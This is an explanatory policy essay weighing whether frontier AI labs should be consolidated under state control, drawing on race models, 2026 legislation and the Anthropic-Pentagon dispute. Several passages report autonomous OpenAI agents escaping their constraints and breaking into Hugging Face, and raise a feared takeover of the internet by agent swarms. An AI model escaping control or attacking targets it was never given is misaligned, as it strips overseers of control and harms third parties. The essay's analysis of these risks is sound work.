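# Should AI Safety Advocates Oppose Government Consolidation of Frontier AI Labs?

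## What is government consolidation, and who wants it?

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are only a handful, most of them American, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. For now, the labs compete with one another under limited regulation, in what amounts to a private race. Under government consolidation, one state would instead bring several labs under its direction, usually as a single programme (a state project), with or without owning them.

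Government consolidation divides AI safety advocates who otherwise agree about the dangers. They worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and nobody can correct them anymore. Many also worry about power concentration, in which a few people use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. Some think a state would guard against loss of control better than competing companies can. Others think a state project would make one or both dangers worse, and that advocates should resist it.

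As of early December 2026, the United States has not nationalized any frontier lab. Whether it has started to depends partly on the definition. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement dependence and national-security vetoes, and that by this measure it is already under way. He is right under that definition, but it is so wide that much of the defence industry would also count as partly nationalized. A better name for what he describes is soft nationalization, meaning growing state control through contracts, security rules, equity stakes and emergency powers, without full ownership.

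### From a contract to a single project

The mildest form of government control is a condition in a purchasing contract. When a government buys AI services, it can set terms, and the lab can accept them or turn down the contract. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over permitted military uses of its models began as a disagreement over such terms.

Security mandates reach further into a company's operations. A clause in the Pentagon's acquisition rules, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors holding sensitive defence information to meet a federal cybersecurity standard and report intrusions within 72 hours. A similar mandate for frontier labs could cover how they store model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), vet staff and publish research. The most restrictive form is classification, which legally limits information to people with a security clearance and a need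 to know.

The federal government can also take equity stakes in companies, as it did in August 2025 when it took roughly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. How much control a stake gives the government depends on its terms. Non-voting shares bring in money but no say in the company's decisions, while voting shares and board seats bring some of both. Ownership and control are separate more often than the word "nationalization" suggests, and a state can direct much of what a company does without owning any of it.

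The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president compel companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' and to supply information about their industry. President Biden relied on the information power in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Reporting is a light use of the statute, but a heavier use might require a lab to serve the government before its other customers.

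The last form of consolidation is a single state project. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, in which the US Army directed universities and private firms in building the atomic bomb, including DuPont, which it never owned. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted an AI equivalent in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Kalash thinks an outright seizure of the labs is unlikely in most democracies.

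Of these five, only the state project is consolidation by itself. The other four leave several separate labs, each deciding what to train and when. They could amount to consolidation if one authority used them to make those decisions for several labs together. A Defense Production Act order to one lab would not qualify, but a set of orders that made every lab pool its chips and staff under a federal director would, even if the labs' ownership didn't change.

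Government consolidation also differs greatly from regulated private development, in which several competing companies work under binding safety and security rules. A regulator can forbid things, including a training run, but the head of a state project decides what gets built. People who ask for "government control" of AI often don't say which of the two they mean.

### Public stakes: the Sanders bill and the White House talks

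The most sweeping public ownership proposal of 2026 came from the left. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like Norway's or Alaska's, that would hold AI stock. Every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would hand over half its equity as a one-time tax. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies would have 90 days from enactment to pay the tax and split off any other lines of business. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, adds that the separated AI company could share no officers or directors with a non-AI firm, and that a company that didn't pay would owe a $1 million penalty on top of the stock.

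A seven-member commission would hold the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would be for a member with AI safety expertise, and others would be for labor, privacy, public safety and fund management. The commission would vote its shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people", according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Shortly before the bill came out, PYMNTS, a trade news site, reported that the government would also get equal board representation at each company. The summary of the bill as introduced includes voting shares but does not mention board seats.

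That omission matters because shareholders in an American company vote on directors, mergers and not much else. The decision to train a new model belongs to managers who answer to the board. With half the votes, the commission would have a lot of influence over who sits on the board, but using that influence to stop a training run would be slower than ordering the company to stop. The same seven people would have this power at every large AI company in the country. The labs would stay separate, and fair competition is one of the goals the commission must promote. But the commission could still hold all the labs back together by coordinating its votes, which makes the bill a borderline case of consolidation.

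The payments to Americans are less certain than public control of the companies. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion, and paying out 5 percent of that each year, or $350 billion, would give each American a little over $1,000. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes that the fund could not sell its shares. The payments would therefore have to come from dividends, and many of the companies make no profit. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing and pointed out that Norway's fund caps its holding in any one company at 10 percent. Munis's *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (2026) found no official cosponsors and reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Sanders he favoured public equity in AI companies but couldn't support a 50 percent stake.

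The Trump administration has its own version. In early June the president told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes in them, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner". His officials disagreed about the purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the equity to fund Trump Accounts, which are savings accounts for American children. Munis noted that, as of mid-June, the White House had not disclosed how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one. By July, Kalash cited reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent. In an interview carried by Newsday, Sanders had already dismissed offers of that size as an attempt to "buy off the public".

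A passive 5 percent stake is far from consolidation. It might even work against safety, because a government that owns part of a company has less reason to investigate it closely, as Kalash and Tad DeHaven, a libertarian analyst at the Cato Institute, both argue. Kalash would put any stake in a ring-fenced fund with capped or suspended votes and leave safety rules to independent regulators. This would protect the regulators from pressure by the ministry that holds the shares, but it would do less about the treasury's financial interest in the labs growing quickly.

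Party lines on this issue are muddled. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick mocked Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private firms after years of calling Democrats socialists.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the leading labs signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but it is a voluntary commitment, a safety promise that a company is not legally bound to keep. It is therefore very far from government consolidation of the labs.

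Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named for the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He is a corporate lawyer by background and used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Hindustan Times, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

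The Force has 120 days to deliver a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The Force's charter also includes the question of whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

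The Force has a much smaller mandate than a state AI project would, though its leadership, with an intelligence chief as chair and the defence secretary as a member, looks a little like the management of one. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the Force will not function as a research laboratory. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry will remain the main manager of risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, though the administration may extend the Force's work or move its functions to a permanent agency. Two House Democrats, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that it would produce any enforceable protections.

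Clayton described the priority to the Journal: "The risk of not being first is high." This matters for anyone weighing consolidation because the officials best placed to run a state project in 2027 currently want to win the race.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, as WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* reported. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, expected more scrutiny of AI and its data centres, though Trump would still be able to veto any federal law.

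Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* gives the later seat counts of at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans, which Wiblin thinks is feasible. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. He doubts that strong rules could attract that many. He sees more hope in narrower bipartisan measures, in provisions attached to bills the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill, and in hearings that put company staff under oath.

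None of this brings a state project closer. Sanders would have to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress and then get it past the same president. The likelier effect is some movement towards regulated private development, which the labs also say they want. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made several proposals on 30 November. They included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting government block training or releases. OpenAI's founders argued the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't. Congress had passed no legislation on the matter eleven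 weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing the frontier.

### The case for consolidation

The safety argument for a state project starts from that stalemate. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, so each keeps going even when its own people would rather stop. According to the Axios reporting, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic did delay pre-training its next model by six weeks, which gives some idea of how long a pause a company will risk while its rivals continue. A single project would have no domestic rival, so its directors could hold a model back for as long as it took to produce a convincing safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Foreign rivals would remain, and the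 research group Forethought has asked how much racing would disappear.

Another argument for consolidation is security. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so a lab gains little by pausing to test a system that a foreign intelligence service has already stolen. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, and so has more extensive access to frontier models than the US government does. If this is even roughly true, corporate security teams are trying to keep out a major intelligence service. A state can add counterintelligence, security clearances and guarded sites, and a single project has fewer entry points to protect.

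Another argument for consolidation is that it would make AI development easier to stop. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the next such incident revealed a fault common to every lab's methods, the safe response would be for all of them to stop. While the labs are private and racing each other, several chief executives would each have to make that decision quickly, unsure whether the others would do the same. In a state project, one official could order the halt without a new statute, and there would be no separate company to sue over it. Foreign governments could also negotiate a joint halt with a single counterpart.

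This is a serious case, but most of it would also support binding rules on private labs. Amodei's proposals would slow every company at once, and Wiblin's answer to theft is a law that makes companies fix their security before they train anything more powerful. Advocates of consolidation therefore also have to show that rules would come too late or that regulators could not keep up with the firms they oversee. The events of 2026 support the first claim, but they also create a problem for advocates, because the president who stands in the way of binding rules would be in command of the project.

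A second argument for public control is democratic, and would hold even if the labs were perfectly careful. Sanders argues that the companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, and that a few billionaires have no right to decide its future alone. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". According to Ackerman, Anthropic says regulators should block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he reads as permission for anything below that number.

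In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim makes a milder argument from history. In 1921, Henry Ford bid for a federal dam and factories at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River. Congress turned him down and later put the river's power under a public body, the Tennessee Valley Authority. The ideas Kim reports for AI include two that don't require a single project: public management of computing capacity, and "golden shares" that would give governments a veto when public safety is at risk.

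The democratic case and the safety case can conflict. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and his bill would give it a body that could try. The bill would also send every American a yearly payment that grows with the value of AI companies. Voters might well use their power to slow the labs, but they might also come to oppose a slowdown because it could reduce their payments.

### Two kinds of opposition

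Much of the loudest opposition to state control has little to do with safety. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, writes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. He sees the current proposals as the latest example, and the appeal to safety as part of what needs resisting.

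Safety advocates who oppose consolidation agree that frontier AI is dangerous but doubt that consolidation would make it safer. They could join free-market opponents in resisting a state project and still disagree with them about mandatory audits. The free-market argument counts against binding rules nearly as much as against nationalization, and many safety advocates who oppose a state project strongly want binding rules. If they borrow that argument to defeat consolidation, it may later be used against the regulation they hoped to have instead.

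There are five main safety objections to consolidation. A state project would put military aims ahead of safety. Classification would hide the work from the outside researchers who now catch mistakes. Courts, whistleblowers and the press would lose much of their power to hold the people in charge accountable. Officials would run the work less competently than the companies do. And the voluntary commitments and public pressure that now restrain the labs would stop working once the labs answered to the state.

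Power concentration is a separate objection. Even a state project that is well run, secure and careful with its models could give whoever controls it power that no court, legislature or rival could check.

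## Would consolidation end the race that makes private development dangerous?

The weight of these objections depends on how dangerous the private race is. If competing companies are likely to lose control of what they build, even a secretive and badly run state project might be safer. The flaws of a state project matter much more if rules could slow the companies down.

Competition can reduce safety even when everyone involved means well. Suppose a lab finds a worrying flaw in a new model and needs three months to fix it. Its rivals will spend those months winning its customers and using their own new models to build better ones, and the lab will bear nearly all the losses from the delay. If it releases the model anyway and something goes badly wrong, it will bear only a small part of the harm, because the rest will fall on everyone else, including people who have never used AI.

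### Signs of the race in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true, and short tests can be adequate, but a lab with no rivals would have had much less reason to hurry.

More recent complaints come from people who left Anthropic, a company founded to be more careful than OpenAI. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the scientist Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton, who had quit shortly before him, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Both knew the company from inside, but they offered judgements rather than measurements.

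There is better evidence that labs find it hard to slow down alone. In late July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among AI leaders that progress might soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.

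On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks worse, and that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors, and because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets that nobody gave them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if labs spent it on making them safe.

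His plan has three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators this access, which reduces its privacy somewhat but takes little time. The steps that would slow the whole industry depend on other labs and on governments.

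Amodei has a stake in how the race is regulated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unrestrained competition is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects, much as Sacks does, that the rules would favour established companies. These are good reasons not to let Amodei write the rules, but they give little reason to doubt that labs feel pressure to keep up with one another.

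Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that labs can still slow down despite this pressure. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause, has also said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. A contributor to Lawfare, a law and security site, noted that this statement was unusual for a market leader.

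People often describe the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. A lab in that position would keep going even if its rivals stopped. Anthropic's statement describes an easier problem, in which each lab would stop if it could be sure the others would too. Anthropic could say this without meaning it, and no rival has tested it. But if the statement is sincere and other labs feel the same way, they need a way to check on one another, and perhaps a law, more than a common owner.

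A laboratory experiment gives some idea of what sets off racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 people in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or Unsafe and move one and a half steps with a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

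The researchers had expected players to take more care when the maximum risk was higher, but behaviour at 60 and 90 percent did not differ significantly. They also found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind. They had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so players had more selfish reason to hold back than a lab whose accident would hurt everyone.

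### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

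The risk depends on four things. The first is the number of teams, *n*. The second is enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The third is the weight of capability, *µ*. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever precautions it takes, and when *µ* is small, a team can easily get ahead by skimping on safety. The fourth is information, meaning whether teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

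In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team chooses the same safety level, *s*, and has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ* from the cut. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals this loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*.

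Armstrong and colleagues published their results as formulas and curves. With *µ* set to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

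Nobody can measure enmity or *µ* for real labs, so these percentages are useless as forecasts, but the direction of the effects is more informative. In the model, more teams and more enmity both increase the danger, and the race is safest when teams know least about one another. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team is more careful the larger its lead, and it cuts precautions to stay in front when the runner-up is close behind.

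As an exception, adding teams can make the race safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At *µ* = 4 and enmity 0.5, for example, the probability of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. A merger would make this race slightly more dangerous, though it is fairly safe to begin with.

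### Merging the American labs

Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But a US government project would merge only the American teams, leaving a foreign rival that may be more hostile than the American labs are to one another.

Suppose four American labs are racing one foreign project, nobody knows anyone's capability, and *µ* is 1. If every team's enmity is 1, merging the American labs cuts the risk from 80 to 50 percent. But the merger might make the race more hostile by turning a commercial contest into one between two states. If enmity was 0.3 for all five teams before the merger and 1 for both teams after it, the risk would rise from 33 to 50 percent. In this version of the model, going from five teams to two reduces the risk only if enmity stays below two and a half times its old level.

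A foreign government might well be that hostile before any merger. The published formulas assume the same enmity between every pair of teams, so they don't cover this case, but the same reasoning works when enmities differ. Suppose enmity between the foreign project and the American labs stays at 1, and only the enmity among the American labs varies. If the American labs mind losing to one another as much as they mind losing to the foreign project, the risk before the merger is 80 percent. If they mind half as much, it is about 70 percent, and if they don't mind at all, about 48 percent. After the merger, the risk is 50 percent in every case.

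Merging the labs helps a lot if they are bitter rivals, but not at all if they don't mind which of them wins, because then they have little reason to cut corners to beat one another. Anything else that made the labs less hostile would bring some of the same benefit. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Common ownership might also help. A public fund that held half the shares of every lab, like the one in the Sanders bill, would gain whichever lab won, although the managers and other shareholders would still want their own lab to come first.

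The model leaves out two things that favour consolidation. It treats the merged project as one more team of unknown ability, but the project would have the chips and staff of several labs and might be well ahead of its foreign rival. With public information and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 80 percent when the leader is 0.2 ahead and 20 percent when it is 0.8 ahead. The model also counts only the winner's mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on an internal research model, which shows that an AI can do damage long before anyone wins a race. If every lab near the frontier can cause an accident like that, there are fewer chances of one when there are fewer labs.

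### What a single project would change

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson accept that a single project would reduce racing among Western companies. They doubt it would do so by much, because teams inside the project could still compete with one another, and regulation could slow the labs down even if they stayed separate.

Competition can also push companies towards safety, in what Hadshar and Davidson call races to the top. Rivals have reason to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also have reason to build safer products, if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. A state project with no domestic rival would lose these incentives.

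In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Something similar happened in September 2026, when Altman promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI after Anthropic had done so. Elon Musk had already suggested that labs let their competitors examine new models before release.

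These examples are encouraging, but a race to the top works best for practices that outsiders can see and that take little time, such as giving evaluators access. Holding back a finished model for a year is a much bigger sacrifice, and a rival that refused to do the same could take the lead. Amodei himself admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence on other labs but also speeds the field up.

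Binding rules could slow down companies that wouldn't follow someone else's example. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that the US government could make American companies limit the pace of frontier development today, with almost no preparation. If so, a state project wouldn't slow development much sooner than rules would.

Even labs willing to agree on a pace of development face a legal problem if they act without the government. Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat such an agreement as a deal among competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, may forbid. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A state project would avoid the problem because there would be no separate competitors, but Congress could also avoid it by exempting safety agreements, which would let the companies stay independent.

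Theorists disagree about whether voluntary agreements would work even if they were legal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race for AGI in which each side keeps going even though it expects to lose overall, because it would lose more if the other side got there first. A promise to pause is unlikely to help because it doesn't change what each side stands to gain or lose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds more room for cooperation. It models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, and shows that going slowly can be in both firms' interest, especially if they are patient and the danger is high. But the firms could also settle into racing, even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development can. A rule that both firms expected the government to enforce could shift them from racing to going slowly, without a merger.

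### The rival abroad

Consolidation could ease the race with China or intensify it. A single project could pool the West's computing power and build a longer lead, which would give it more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But Hadshar and Davidson think China might respond by centralizing its own work, trying harder to steal models or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project. And if the government had merged the labs to beat China, its leaders would find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

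*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states and finds that both keep racing when they are nearly level and fear the other's victory more than a catastrophe. If they think losing control would be bad enough, pausing is in both states' own interest. A smaller prize for the winner also makes a pause possible in more cases. American leaders describe the prize as enormous. President Trump rejected the September proposal to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter" (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). A state project run by people who believe this would end the race among American labs but continue the one with China.

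### Protecting models from theft

Hadshar and Davidson accept much of the security argument for consolidation. All else being equal, they expect a single project's models to be harder to steal, because it would have more to spend on defence than any separate lab.

All else might not be equal, because a single project would be a more tempting target. A spy who broke into it could get the best work of all the merged labs instead of just one lab's. Foreign governments would probably attack it harder, and perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project might even be easier to get into. It would have fewer networks, but possibly more buildings and employees than the separate labs combined, and each is a possible way in.

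The government could also protect separate labs, either by providing security itself or by setting high standards and making the companies meet them. The companies might well comply because they have a lot of money at stake. Better security technology could also make strong protection cheap enough for several projects. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the US government couldn't secure more than one lab, but they note that they are not security experts.

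They conclude that a single project would do more to keep models from weaker thieves, such as criminals and smaller states, than from China. Extra protection might stop a group with few resources, but China has skilled intelligence services and would have a stronger motive to steal the models than before, so it might still succeed. This is a real argument for consolidation for anyone who mainly worries about terrorists obtaining dangerous AI, but a weaker one for anyone who hopes consolidation will secure America's lead and give it time to slow down.

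### How confident is the case against merging?

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They do not think it would greatly reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, because they expect China to speed up and believe regulation could manage much of the racing among Western companies. But they call their work a rough research note, say the overall effect is very unclear, and warn readers against being very confident that centralizing would be good. People who cite them against consolidation should mention this uncertainty.

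They also list ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be secure enough, China might lack the chips to respond, or regulation might fail to slow the Western labs. When they published in December 2024, it was easier to hope that regulation would arrive in time. Two years later, Congress has still not passed a law to slow the labs, even after the attack on Hugging Face. This makes the private race look worse than they expected, although it doesn't show that a state project would have moved more slowly.

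Their view also depends on how likely they think loss of control is. They put the chance of a resulting catastrophe below 10 percent, which is lower than many of their peers' estimates. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could agree with everything they say about power and still prefer a single project if it reduced that risk by even a fifth.

Hadshar and Davidson think the number of projects matters less than how well people design and govern them. A badly regulated race and an unaccountable state monopoly could both end in disaster, and there are better versions of each. One of their suggestions is to keep several companies but require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The body could slow all the labs without running any of them, though it would need enough expertise to judge the models and enough independence to refuse approval.

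## Would military aims push safety aside?

A body that can slow AI development will do so only if its leaders want to. Critics of consolidation expect the leaders of a state project to want better weapons and intelligence sooner.

The argument is that a government taking control of some of the country's most valuable companies would need a strong public justification, most likely national security. A programme with that purpose would answer to the defence and intelligence agencies, or depend on them for money and political support. Those agencies would then set its goals and deadlines and decide how much risk was acceptable. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, would have to compete with weapons and intelligence work for chips and researchers.

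The first step is likely but not certain. Sanders defends public ownership on democratic grounds. A security justification also doesn't have to put soldiers in charge. Congress gave the atomic programme to a civilian commission in 1946 and much of the space race to a civilian agency, NASA, in 1958. But the Atomic Energy Commission spent its early years mostly making bombs, because the armed forces were its main customer. A civilian director may change little if military requirements determine what the organization produces.

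Alignment research at private labs already competes for chips and staff with products that customers are waiting for. Military demands are a special problem only if they are harder to refuse than commercial ones. The best evidence on that is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

### A department in a hurry

The dispute came as the Pentagon was trying to adopt AI much faster. (Since September 2025 the Trump administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War.) In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy built around seven projects. According to the department's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, they include AI-powered swarms, software agents that help manage battles, and quicker ways to turn intelligence into weapons.

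In remarks carried by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth also said that the department would treat barriers in several areas, including "test and evaluation", as "operational risks". He may have meant that testing itself is a barrier, or that bureaucracy slows testing. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the Barrier Removal Board he created, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI.

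Some of those requirements may be useless paperwork. But a state project under the same department would be exposed to the same kind of board. A few officials could drop the project's safety tests at a monthly meeting if the tests existed only as internal policy, but not if Congress had written them into law.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic let the military use Claude for many purposes, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an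 AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new AI platform for military staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January Hegseth ordered similar wording in all the department's contracts for AI services.

Amodei explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address. A promise to stay within the law gives little protection against uses the law doesn't cover. He also offered more than once to help the department switch suppliers.

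The Pentagon also had a reasonable principle on its side, which is that elected leaders and their officers answer for how the country fights. A commander can't stop in the middle of an operation to check a supplier's terms. Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

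On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Using the Act would also have been a big step towards soft nationalization.

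Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

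### Two laws and two rulings

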